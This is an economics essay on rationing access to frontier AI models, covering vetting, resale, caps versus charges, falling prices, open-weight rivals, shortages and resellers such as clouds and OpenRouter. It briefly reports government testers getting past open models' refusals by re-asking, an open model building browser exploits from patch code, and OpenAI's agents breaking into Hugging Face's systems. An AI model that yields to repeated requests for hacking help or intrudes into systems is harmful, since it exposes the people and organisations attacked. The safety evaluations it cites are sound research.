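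The vetted ration is perfect here because the example assumes that someone can see each person's need. Weitzman rules this out, since governments usually lack the information or the authority. But imperfect vetting still beats the equal ration if it gets fewer than one person in four wrong and its mistakes run evenly in both directions. Each mistake, whether it takes a high need for a low one or the reverse, puts a person's share off by 6 million tokens, for a squared gap of 36. Vetting may also be slow. Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing?* argues that American states spent so long fighting over how to distribute COVID-19 vaccines fairly that people died waiting.

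The model has a bigger gap when the good is dangerous. It measures need by how much someone buys compared with others on the same income, so a determined attacker counts as having high need. If the advertising agency were an attacker, it would get 11 million tokens under pricing and 10 million under the equal ration, and only the vetted ration could leave it with none.

Actual rate limits are also far from equal rations. An Anthropic customer on the Scale tier may spend 400 times as much per month as one on the Start tier, and OpenAI's tiers depend on past purchases. A volunteer who has never spent much starts on the lowest tier, so the tiers restore much of the income effect that a ration could remove. Providers have a business reason for this, since a long record of paid bills is some evidence that a customer is genuine. Weitzman also warns that his model ignores where the money from a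 price goes, which might matter more than anything the model includes.

Queues ration access by making people wait. *Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah, 1987) compared them with rations and markets, partly because an open market was not a realistic option in centrally planned economies. In a shop, someone on a low wage gives up less by standing in line than someone on a high wage. Nobody has to stand in line with a software request, so the harm from waiting depends mostly on how urgent the work is. A two-hour delay does a lot of harm to a bank in the middle of a break-in but almost none to an attacker who has been planning for weeks.

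### Equal shares and resale

Some goods seem too important to distribute according to income, as the economist James Tobin argued in a 1970 essay. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003), which borrows the essay's title, summarises his programme. Tobin wanted to give the poor cash to spend at market prices, and to provide everyone with equal shares, outside the market, of things "essential to life and citizenship", such as education, food and basic housing. Milton Friedman agreed about the cash but not about the equal shares.

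According to Weitzman, Tobin also stressed that the choice between a price and a quota can depend on how much supply responds to price. If high prices for AI lead companies to build more data centres, holding prices down and rationing what exists will leave everyone with less later. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, a higher price mostly changes who gets the chips.

An equal share may be more useful to one person than to another, and letting people trade seems an obvious remedy. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012 draft, published 2013) shows that trade can make a lottery better than an ordinary market. In its model, people differ in how much they value a good and how much money they have, and nobody can borrow.

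Suppose there are enough access passes for a quarter of the population, and that people's budgets and the values they place on a pass are each spread evenly between zero and $1,000, independently of each other. The market price is then $500, because half the people can afford that and half of those think a pass is worth it. These buyers value their passes at $750 on average. If the passes are instead given out by a free lottery and can't be resold, the average is only $500, because winning doesn't depend on how much someone values a pass.

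With resale, winners who don't much want a pass sell it, while those who value it highly keep it. The model's equations give a resale price of about $566 and an average value of about $783. The highest possible average is $875, reached when the passes go to the quarter of people who value them most. The lottery does better than the market because it gives passes to many people who value them highly but could not have bought one.

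The same trade defeats an eligibility rule. In the model, it's good for a pass to go to whoever values it most, but a safety rule is meant to exclude certain buyers however much they value access. The attacker in the earlier example expected to make $45,000 before paying for tokens. A vetted student who would get $100 of use out of a pass gains by selling it to that attacker at almost any price between $100 and $45,000, and the bank's engineer, whose fix is worth $10,000, can't outbid the attacker. Vetting then determines who gets paid for the pass but doesn't keep the attacker from getting access.

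Che and colleagues do find that free resale attracts speculators who claim the good only to sell it. They propose taxing resale and paying people who have little use for the good to stay out. That would discourage the student from applying for a pass just to sell it, but an attacker who stands to make $45,000 can absorb a large tax. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, Williams's paper on pollution regulation, shows that fixed quotas can work better than tradable ones when the things being regulated are poor substitutes for one another. A million tokens used by a vetted engineer and a million used by an attacker are very poor substitutes, so fixed quotas may also work better for AI access.

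Allowing resale only among people who have passed the same check would keep most of the benefit without this problem. But the developer would need to know who is using the access after each sale, and a reseller who passes buyers' requests through their own account hides the buyers' identities.

### A cap or a charge when the effects are uncertain

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed total supply. A government or developer worried about harm also has to decide how much risky use to allow, usually without knowing exactly what a limit will cost. It can cap use and let the cost vary, or charge for use and let the amount vary. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines which approach is likely to cause the smaller loss if the cap or charge is set at the wrong level.

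Weitzman handles pollution by treating clean air as the good, and the same trick works here. Let q be the amount of risky use that people give up each day. The benefit B(q) is the harm avoided, and the cost C(q) is the value of the work that users lose. The regulator picks either the q at which it expects the next unit of benefit to equal the next unit of cost, or the charge that should produce that q. The expected advantage of the charge over the cap is

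Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The variance σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost, which is what users lose by giving up one more unit. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and is positive because users give up their least valuable work first. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, and is negative because each further cut prevents less harm than the one before. The charge does better than the cap when Δ is positive, and worse when it is negative. Since σ² and C″² are both positive, the charge does better whenever marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit.

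A charge lets users act on information that the regulator lacks. If cutting back costs more than expected, they cut back less, which saves them money but allows more harm than planned.

Suppose the regulator may misjudge marginal cost by $4 per million tokens in either direction, so σ² = 16. Marginal cost rises by $2 per million for each extra billion tokens users give up, so C″ = 2. A $4 error therefore changes the amount they give up by 2 billion tokens. Being able to adjust this amount saves users an average of $4,000 a day.

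Now suppose the danger is that attackers will find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. Unrepaired flaws pile up quickly once scanning passes the level the volunteers can keep up with, so the marginal benefit curve is steep, say B″ = −6. Drifting 2 billion tokens from the target then causes $12,000 a day in expected harm. The formula gives 16 × (−6 + 2) / 8 = −8, in thousands of dollars, so the cap is better by $8,000 a day.

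Spam is different, because the thousandth message does about as much harm as the first. With B″ = −0.5, missing the target costs only $1,000, and the formula gives 16 × (−0.5 + 2) / 8 = 3. The charge is better by $3,000 a day, which fits the earlier finding that prices deter spam reasonably well.

The formula leaves out uncertainty about the harm itself, which hurts a cap and a charge almost equally unless cutting back tends to be costliest when it would prevent the most harm. AI may well be such a case, because a more capable model is both more useful to honest customers and more dangerous in the wrong hands. Weitzman corrects for this by taking the covariance between surprises in cost and surprises in harm, dividing it by C″, and subtracting the result from the charge's advantage over the cap. In the spam example, a covariance of 8 would reduce that advantage by $4,000 and make the cap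 the better choice.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that comparing slopes still works when several governments regulate separately and the harm crosses borders. The result assumes that the governments' uncertainties are independent, which is doubtful when the same few models are sold almost everywhere.

The choice between a cap and a charge also matters more the longer a mistake would last. If the regulator could correct either one instantly, there would be no difference between them. A developer can change its rate limits in an afternoon, so the choice matters less to a developer than to a legislature that may not return to the subject for years.

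The formula's most serious omission is that users differ in how much harm they do. Weitzman extends the model to many producers with different costs and finds that this tends to favour a charge, because those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. That is an advantage only if every unit they give up prevents the same harm, and Diamond's work on surcharges shows what goes wrong when it doesn't. A cap has a similar problem, since it restricts heavy users whether or not they are dangerous. The formula can help in choosing between a charge and a cap, but neither can target dangerous users until someone can identify them.

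### Access as a right

The strongest claim for equal access is that AI should not be an ordinary commodity. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies trained their models on knowledge the public produced over centuries, so the public has a claim on what the models can do. It compares this to public libraries, which lend books to people who cannot afford them. It also argues that AI is becoming necessary for education and work, and that if only some people can pay for it, success will depend on money rather than skill. The European Union's AI Act regulates risky systems but gives citizens no right to use any system.

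Crowcroft and colleagues include the word "intergenerational" because unlimited use would also harm people, by consuming energy that future generations need. They want the law to both protect access and restrain resource use. Societies accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. In a book chapter that Brookings (2016) posted online, the economist Arthur Okun describes social and political rights that Americans hold equally even though this sacrifices some efficiency.

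A right to AI would have to specify an amount. Epoch AI estimated the total capacity of the newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 at 20 billion tokens a second with short inputs. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is 216,000 tokens a day each, which is plenty for conversation. With the long inputs typical of agents, the equal share falls to 5,400 tokens a day, or about 4,000 words. That capacity looks like enough to guarantee everyone a good chatbot but not an agent that works all day, and much of the economic advantage now comes from agents.

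The library argument is also weaker than it looks. If the public has a claim because its writing trained the models, a tax on AI companies could settle that claim as well as free access could. The argument from necessity is stronger, since someone shut out of a job or a course needs the tool itself. But they usually need a competent general model, and a right to that would not have to include the strongest one.

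The strongest models are harder to include in a right of equal access because they are dangerous. A right to use Mythos would cover both a bank's engineer and someone attacking the bank. The right could have exceptions, as most rights do, but someone would then have to decide who falls under them and hear appeals from people wrongly refused. Equal access to an ordinary model doesn't require these decisions, because a modest ration is safe enough to give people without asking who they are.

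## How changes in supply alter who gets access

Prices and quotas divide up the supply available at a given time, but that supply keeps changing. Companies install more chips, the cost of a given job falls, and rival developers catch up, often with models that anyone can download. Each of these changes gives access to people whom a price, quota or vetting rule kept out a year earlier. Shortages reduce access, and in 2026 they occurred alongside these changes.

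### More chips

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include Rubin, its next generation of chips.

Agents have gained more than these figures indicate. Li found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in one year. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times in that year. Agents have long inputs, so they benefit most from hardware that moves data quickly.

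Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. People elsewhere can use models hosted in America, but only while the developer and the US government allow it, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June.

### How long a price barrier lasts

The second process is a fall in the cost of getting a particular job done. Suppose the job costs P today, a user can afford b, and the cost falls by a factor of d every year. After t years the job costs P/dᵗ, and the user can afford it once that equals b. Solving for t gives

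t = ln(P/b) / ln(d)

If a thorough search of a large program for security flaws costs $20,000, a volunteer with $200 can't afford one until the price falls a hundredfold. That would take two years if the price fell tenfold each year.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a tenfold difference in budget changes it by only one year. Someone with $2,000 waits one year and someone with $20 waits three. An attacker who already has $20,000 doesn't wait, so a price barrier mainly delays people with little money.

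The result depends heavily on d, and researchers disagree about it.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Time from $20,000 to $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to complete a task, since 2023 | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest models at a given test score, 2024–25 | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Zhu | List prices per token across the market, adjusted for ability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

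Epoch AI published its figure in September 2026. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the token price at the time, so their estimate accounts for newer models that cost less per token but use more tokens. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power that a dollar of chip spending buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. If prices fell only because of hardware improvements at that rate, the volunteer would wait more than 11 years.

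In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to build something closer to an official price index. Existing models hardly got cheaper. Almost all the decline came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. Zhu's much lower rate partly reflects the choice to cover the whole market instead of following the cheapest model at each level of ability. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other estimates imply. Zhu also couldn't establish any fall in the cost of a completed task, though the task data were too thin to refute Epoch AI's figure.

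The volunteer only needs one job done and can pick whichever model does it most cheaply, so the faster estimates seem more relevant to her. They may still be too optimistic, since they rely on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares two models on OpenAI's July 2026 price list, the budget model GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5, the flagship released 11 weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lower on the other 14, including a test of recalling details from long inputs, where it scored 41% against 82%. A user who wanted short coding help could switch to Luna and save 80%, but someone searching a large codebase might get much worse results.

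The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. Prices at the top of the market have not fallen in the same way. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on a test rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore afford last year's best model fairly soon but may never afford the current one.

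### Imitation by rivals

A lower price will not give an unvetted customer access to Mythos. But a rival that builds a similar model and publishes the weights can give that customer much the same ability without checking who they are.

Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months, compared with about three the previous October. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.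 These tests differ too much to show whether the gap is closing.

Open models struggled more with the simulated attacks than with the short tasks. In one 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

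Imitation can remove a price barrier much sooner than the formula predicts. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 at the prices AISI used in July 2026. The price fell 45-fold in about eight months, which would have taken 20 months at a tenfold drop per year. The comparison slightly favors V4-Pro because it leaves out the simulated networks, where V4-Pro did worse, but that wouldn't matter to an attacker with a simple task.

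The open models also rarely refused requests from AISI's testers. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past those refusals by asking again.

### What defenders can do with a head start

If rivals will match a model within months, restricting it can only delay attackers' access to the ability. During that delay, vetted defenders have it while most attackers don't. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

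The value of that time depends on how fast repairs reach the computers that need them. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day, take two months to write and test a repair, and then half of the remaining exposed systems install it each month. A quarter of the systems are still exposed if attackers get a comparable model after four months, but only one in 32 if they get it after seven. Attackers could therefore do eight times as much damage at the short end of AISI's range as at the long end.

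Publishing the code of a repair before users receive it can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can work backwards from the code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, producing working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Finding the flaws may have required a stronger model, but GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was enough to exploit them. So for flaws like these, the head start ends when the repair becomes public. Developers can protect users by keeping the code private until the update is ready to install, but this is awkward for open-source projects that work in public.

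A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. But open models also help defenders. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A hospital that never gets into a restricted programme may be better off with a good open model than with a better closed one that only others can use.

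There is little evidence yet on whether defenders have used the time well. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but the polls covered only individuals, so they would miss most attacks on companies, and they ended before the autumn.

### When demand outruns supply

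Shortages slow all of this down and affect some users more than others. Epoch AI expects a computing shortage to raise the price of the most capable models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Supply grows slowly because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, but demand can change within weeks. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, quadrupled between January and March 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power.

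Customers with long contracts are protected, and everyone else has to absorb the whole shortage. Imagine a market with 100 units of computing capacity, 80 of them under fixed-price contracts. New customers arrive who want another 10 units at the old price. The contract holders keep their 80, so the remaining customers want 30 units and there are 20. If a 1% rise in price cuts their use by about half a percent, the price has to rise to 2.25 times its old level before demand fits supply. Had all the customers been paying the market price, a rise of 21% would have been enough. (This assumes the contract holders don't resell capacity they could do without. If they did, the price would rise less.)

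Even very large buyers can have too little computing capacity under contract. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its securities filing of 2 November reported a $567 million operating loss for that quarter, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments protect Anthropic from the next shortage, but they tie up capacity that smaller firms might have rented. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year, faster than the computing power of the chips sold, so its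 share of total computing power is probably rising.

In the formula, a shortage can raise P or lower d. If it doubles the price of the volunteer's search, she waits about three and a half months longer, and if it slows the yearly fall in price from tenfold to fivefold, she waits almost a year longer. Zhu's index stopped falling between January and July 2026, when capacity was tight, but seven months of noisy data aren't enough to establish the cause.

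Cheap models fell in price despite the shortage. In August, OpenAI said it was cutting the price of Luna by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Small models can get cheaper during a shortage because they need far less computing power per answer and compete with Chinese models that customers can easily switch to. The strongest models have fewer substitutes, so scarcity affects their price more.

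### Do restrictions send users elsewhere?

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, while the US government was tightening control over who could use the best American models. K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called this "concerning" and argued that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules. Investors took K3 seriously as a competitor, and Fortune (2026) reports that its launch sent shares in another Chinese AI company down 40% in two days.

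K3 is a substitute for at least some purposes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. They contrast the two models with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025, which in their view hardly anyone used for valuable work.

Few people can run K3 themselves, though. The investor Tunguz gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If each is compressed to half a byte, as Epoch AI assumed for an earlier Kimi model, the weights alone would fill the memory of about eight Nvidia GB200 chips. Most users would have to rent those chips or pay a company that hosts the model, so the shortage would still affect them.

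By autumn, many American companies were using Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

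The two cases show that leaving is now practical, so a restriction that causes enough trouble will probably drive some customers away. Neither case shows that restrictions caused the switch. The House report says that companies chose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, and Ars Technica also attributes the shift to rising AI bills. A company that had left because it couldn't get into a vetted programme would be better evidence. The chairs' proposed ban would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models, and federal review of new models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones.

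### Whether a short delay is worth the cost

A restriction may be worthwhile even if a substitute will arrive in six months. In the earlier patching example, suppose attackers would do $1 billion of damage if they got the model while every system was exposed, and that the damage would fall in proportion to the share of systems repaired. Suppose also that each month of restriction costs honest users without access $100 million in lost work.

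| Months of delay | Damage avoided ($ million) | Cost to honest users ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 4 | 750 | 400 | 350 |
| 5 | 875 | 500 | 375 |
| 6 | 938 | 600 | 338 |
| 7 | 969 | 700 | 269 |

A two-month delay is worse than none, because by then the repair is only just ready and nobody has installed it. The best delay is five months, which falls within AISI's range for how long open models take to catch up. If an open model arrives after four months, the restriction was still worth $350 million, but extending it after that costs another $100 million a month and protects almost nobody. The developer should then loosen the restriction, even though the model is no less dangerous.

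The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on defenders writing repairs. If nobody does, every row of the table is a loss. The conclusion also depends on whether open models catch up with the model in question after the usual lag. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If catching up with those two models takes longer than usual, the case for restricting them is stronger.

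The head start also renews with each new model if vetted defenders get it first, so they stay several months ahead for as long as developers keep improving their models and rivals keep trailing. Defenders then have to find and repair flaws at that pace indefinitely. A large bank can probably manage this, but a volunteer maintainer would probably need help.

Delaying wider access helps less when there is no flaw to fix in the meantime. A few months is long enough to fix a browser but not to prepare a population for a new pathogen, so a short period of exclusivity is a weaker argument for restricting biological abilities than cyber ones. The lag may also be different for biology, since AISI tested only cyber abilities and cautions against applying its results to other fields.

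## Authorised intermediaries: clouds, resellers and aggregators

Many customers get access through a cloud company, reseller, routing service or application instead of directly from the developer. These intermediaries change what access costs, and the developer often depends on them to know who the customer is.

### Who stands in between

The largest channel is the cloud marketplace, where a company that already rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add a model to the same bill. The cloud provider charges the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Cloud sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports fees of about $351 million on $2.16 billion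 of sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. The fee rate may have risen since. Anthropic's payments to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales, though not all of those partners are clouds.

A cloud provider knows which company pays and how much it spends. It also sees Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms. Anthropic's share prospectus lists this as a risk because the cloud providers sell rival models.

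On Amazon's Bedrock service, the seller depends on the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude and Amazon as the seller of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. A bank that buys Claude on Bedrock therefore has a contract with Anthropic, and must cooperate if Anthropic asks it to verify its identity and how it uses the model. Amazon's extra terms for Qwen consist of links to the models' licences, so any vetting is largely up to Amazon.

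Enterprise resellers sell access to companies along with support or a wider software contract, usually for a privately negotiated discount or commission. A reseller tends to know the client and the project, but it may not see the requests if they go straight to the developer. Anthropic's terms forbid reselling its services without its express approval, so the company can require client checks before it approves a reseller.

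A routing service, or aggregator, gives customers one account and one API for many developers' models. The best known is OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe bought in November 2026. OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists a fee of 5.5% on credit purchases, or 8% on its business plan. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimated that OpenRouter handled roughly 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, about 2% of a world total of 5,000 to 7,000 trillion. By October it was handling 790 trillion a month, according to IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026). Its share is probably higher now, unless total use also grew nearly eightfold in those five months.

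OpenRouter asks new customers for little information. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), they may have to give an email address or other contact details, and they can pay by card or cryptocurrency. OpenRouter can demand more information later to confirm that a customer is following a developer's rules. It screens requests to detect known child abuse material and malware, but by default it doesn't keep their text after sorting it into broad categories.

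Applications built on a model, such as coding tools, usually charge for the whole product and keep what is left after paying for tokens. They often see the most context, including the user's files and what the user is trying to do. Anthropic lets customers build such products but holds them responsible for all activity under their accounts. Its *Commercial Terms* require both the customer and the customer's users to follow Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries. The software platform DataRobot passes these requirements on to its own customers by listing both documents in its *AI Policy*.

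Unlike unauthorised relays, all these channels are open about where their access comes from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service as documented channels because they disclose how they get access from the developer.

A sale can also pass through more than one intermediary. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 26 August, OpenRouter sent 259 billion tokens, worth $1.73 million, to Claude through a platform on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon kept 16% of such a sale, a customer who bought $100 of Claude would pay $105.50 and Anthropic would receive $84.

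### Two margins on one sale

When two firms in a chain can each set a price, users can end up paying more than if one firm controlled the whole chain. Economists call this double marginalisation. Suppose users buy 100 − p units of access at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs the developer $20 to serve. If the developer sells directly, its profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of $60, when it sells 40 units and makes $1,600.

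Suppose the developer sells only through an intermediary that chooses its own price. An intermediary that pays w per unit earns (p − w)(100 − p), so its best price is halfway between w and 100. The developer then sells (100 − w)/2 units and earns (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is $60. The intermediary charges $80 and sells 20 units. Together the firms make $1,200, less than the developer made alone, because neither firm, when setting its markup, counts the sales that the other loses as a result. Users who would have paid between $60 and $80 lose access.

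Clouds mostly charge differently. Under its Bedrock terms, Anthropic can change the published rates for Claude, so Amazon takes a share of a price that Anthropic sets. Taking a share does far less damage in the same example.

| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Developer's profit | Intermediary's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells directly | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | – |
| Intermediary sets its own price | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 |
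| Intermediary takes 16% of sales | $61.90 | 38 | $1,219 | $377 |
| Intermediary takes 35% of sales | $65.38 | 35 | $779 | $792 |

A percentage fee raises the price only because the developer has to cover its $20 cost from a smaller part of each dollar. If serving cost nothing, the fee wouldn't affect the price. Anthropic's serving costs are low compared with its prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs in the first half of 2026, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. So the clouds' fees probably add little to what users pay, even though they take a good deal from Anthropic. An intermediary that sets its own markup would be a bigger worry, because it would add a second margin to a large first one.

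The two firms can also avoid the problem with a fixed fee. If the developer sells units at their $20 cost, the intermediary's best price is $60, and it makes $1,600 before the fee. Any fee between $800 and $1,200 leaves both firms better off than if each added its own margin.

Small buyers can pay proportionally higher fees. OpenRouter's *Simplifying our platform fee* (2025) set a minimum fee of 80 cents, which added 16% to a $5 purchase but made no difference to a $100 one. But an intermediary's margin does little to stop misuse. A 5.5% margin would add $23 to the cost of the attacker's $422 break-in in the earlier example.

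### Who pays for a tax or a check

A tax on tokens, or a rule that makes sellers check their customers, adds to the cost of each sale. In a competitive market, the share of that cost that buyers pay is

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage change in the amount supplied or demanded when the price changes by 1%, ignoring the minus sign for demand. If buyers pay a share b of the cost, demand falls in proportion to b times the demand elasticity, and supply falls in proportion to (1 − b) times the supply elasticity. Buyers and sellers must cut back by the same amount, so setting these equal gives the formula.

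Suppose a new rule costs $1 per million tokens. During a shortage, sellers can't add much capacity at any price, and they would keep running their existing chips even if they earned a bit less. If the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, users pay 17 cents of the dollar and sellers absorb 83. Once companies have had time to adjust how much capacity they build, the supply elasticity might be 2, and users would pay 80 cents. A rule introduced during a shortage may therefore raise users' prices only a little at first.

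In this model, prices adjust, so it makes no difference whether the law collects the money from the user, the intermediary or the developer. A rule that covers only one channel has very different effects, however. If only resellers have to check customers, many customers can switch to buying directly, so demand for resellers' services is very elastic. With a demand elasticity of 10 and a supply elasticity of 2, resellers would absorb 83 cents of the dollar even in the long run. Some would close, and the developer's own sales team would take on their customers.

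The formula is less reliable where sellers have market power. In the double-margin example, a $10 checking cost for the intermediary raises the final price by only $2.50. The developer cuts its wholesale price by $5 to protect its sales, and the intermediary absorbs the remaining $2.50. Sales fall from 20 units to 17.5.

The formula also covers only costs that rise with sales. An annual audit costs about the same however many tokens a firm sells, so it mainly affects which firms stay in business.

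### When intermediaries widen access

Competition between intermediaries can remove the second margin. If several firms can buy access at $60 and customers can easily switch between them, none can charge much more than $60 plus its own costs. Switching is easy on a routing service such as OpenRouter, where Borri and colleagues found that the average account uses more than five models and 70% of users buy from at least two providers. According to IlSoftware.it's *Perché Stripe compra OpenRouter* (2026), several companies may host the same model at different prices and speeds, and OpenRouter can try another host when the first runs out of capacity. The benefit is probably greatest for open-weight models, because anyone with the hardware can host them. A closed model's developer decides who may sell it and can keep its own margin however hard the sellers compete.

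Intermediaries can also reach people the developer would not serve. Suppose a group of small firms would buy 60 − p units in total at a price of p dollars per unit, so none of them buys at the direct price of $60. The developer sells access in bulk to a local reseller for $30 a unit, and the reseller charges $40. The small firms buy 20 units. The developer makes an extra $200, and the reseller makes $200 before its own costs.

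This works only if customers who would pay $60 can't buy from the reseller at $40. If even eight of the 40 units sold directly moved to the reseller, the developer would lose $30 on each, or $240 in all, and would be better off cancelling the discount. So the reseller has to know who its customers are for commercial reasons as well as safety.

Clouds widen access even without discounts. According to Reuters, Anthropic says in its prospectus that the clouds' sales networks bring in customers at a scale that would be hard for one company to match. A hospital that already has a contract with Microsoft may be able to add a model in days, whereas a new supplier would have to go through months of purchasing and security reviews. At the other end of the market, OpenRouter offers a free plan that allows 50 requests a day on more than 25 models.

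### Relying on the intermediary to know the customer

A developer that sells through an intermediary has to trust it to notice bad customers, but the intermediary earns its fee only when it makes a sale. Companies that rent out raw computing power face a similar conflict.

Suppose 1,000 customers each buy $422 of tokens through a router that charges 5.5%. The router earns about $23,200. One of the customers is an attacker who will cause $1 million of damage. A check that costs $15 per customer would catch the attacker half the time, and one honest customer in ten would leave to avoid it. The check would prevent $500,000 of damage on average, but it would cost the router about $17,300 in expenses and lost fees, or three-quarters of what it earns. Unless the router has to pay for the damage, it has no financial reason to run the check.

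Even a careful intermediary may hide its customers from the developer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways, the software that relays use to pass on requests. By default, none of them tied each customer to a separate credential with the developer. When a gateway sends everyone's requests through one shared credential, the developer can't tell whether a hundred suspicious requests came from one person or many, and blocking the credential cuts off every customer who uses it.

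Only the router can then identify the account that sent a request, and it may not have kept the text. But unlike developers, routers can follow an account across the whole market. The data OpenRouter licensed to Borri and colleagues show how many requests each anonymised account sent to each model each day. When a customer splits a job among four developers, the router can see the whole pattern, while each developer sees nothing unusual.

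### Making the intermediary check

Developers rely mainly on contracts. OpenRouter's customers must follow each developer's terms and make their own customers do the same, and OpenRouter can cut someone off when a developer asks. Like Anthropic, OpenRouter forbids customers to resell API access. These clauses cost little and don't require disclosing information about honest users, but they mostly take effect after someone has noticed a problem. They also give developers power over competition. Anthropic can use the same clause to refuse a low-priced reseller as well as a careless one, and that clause also forbids customers to use Claude to build a competing product.

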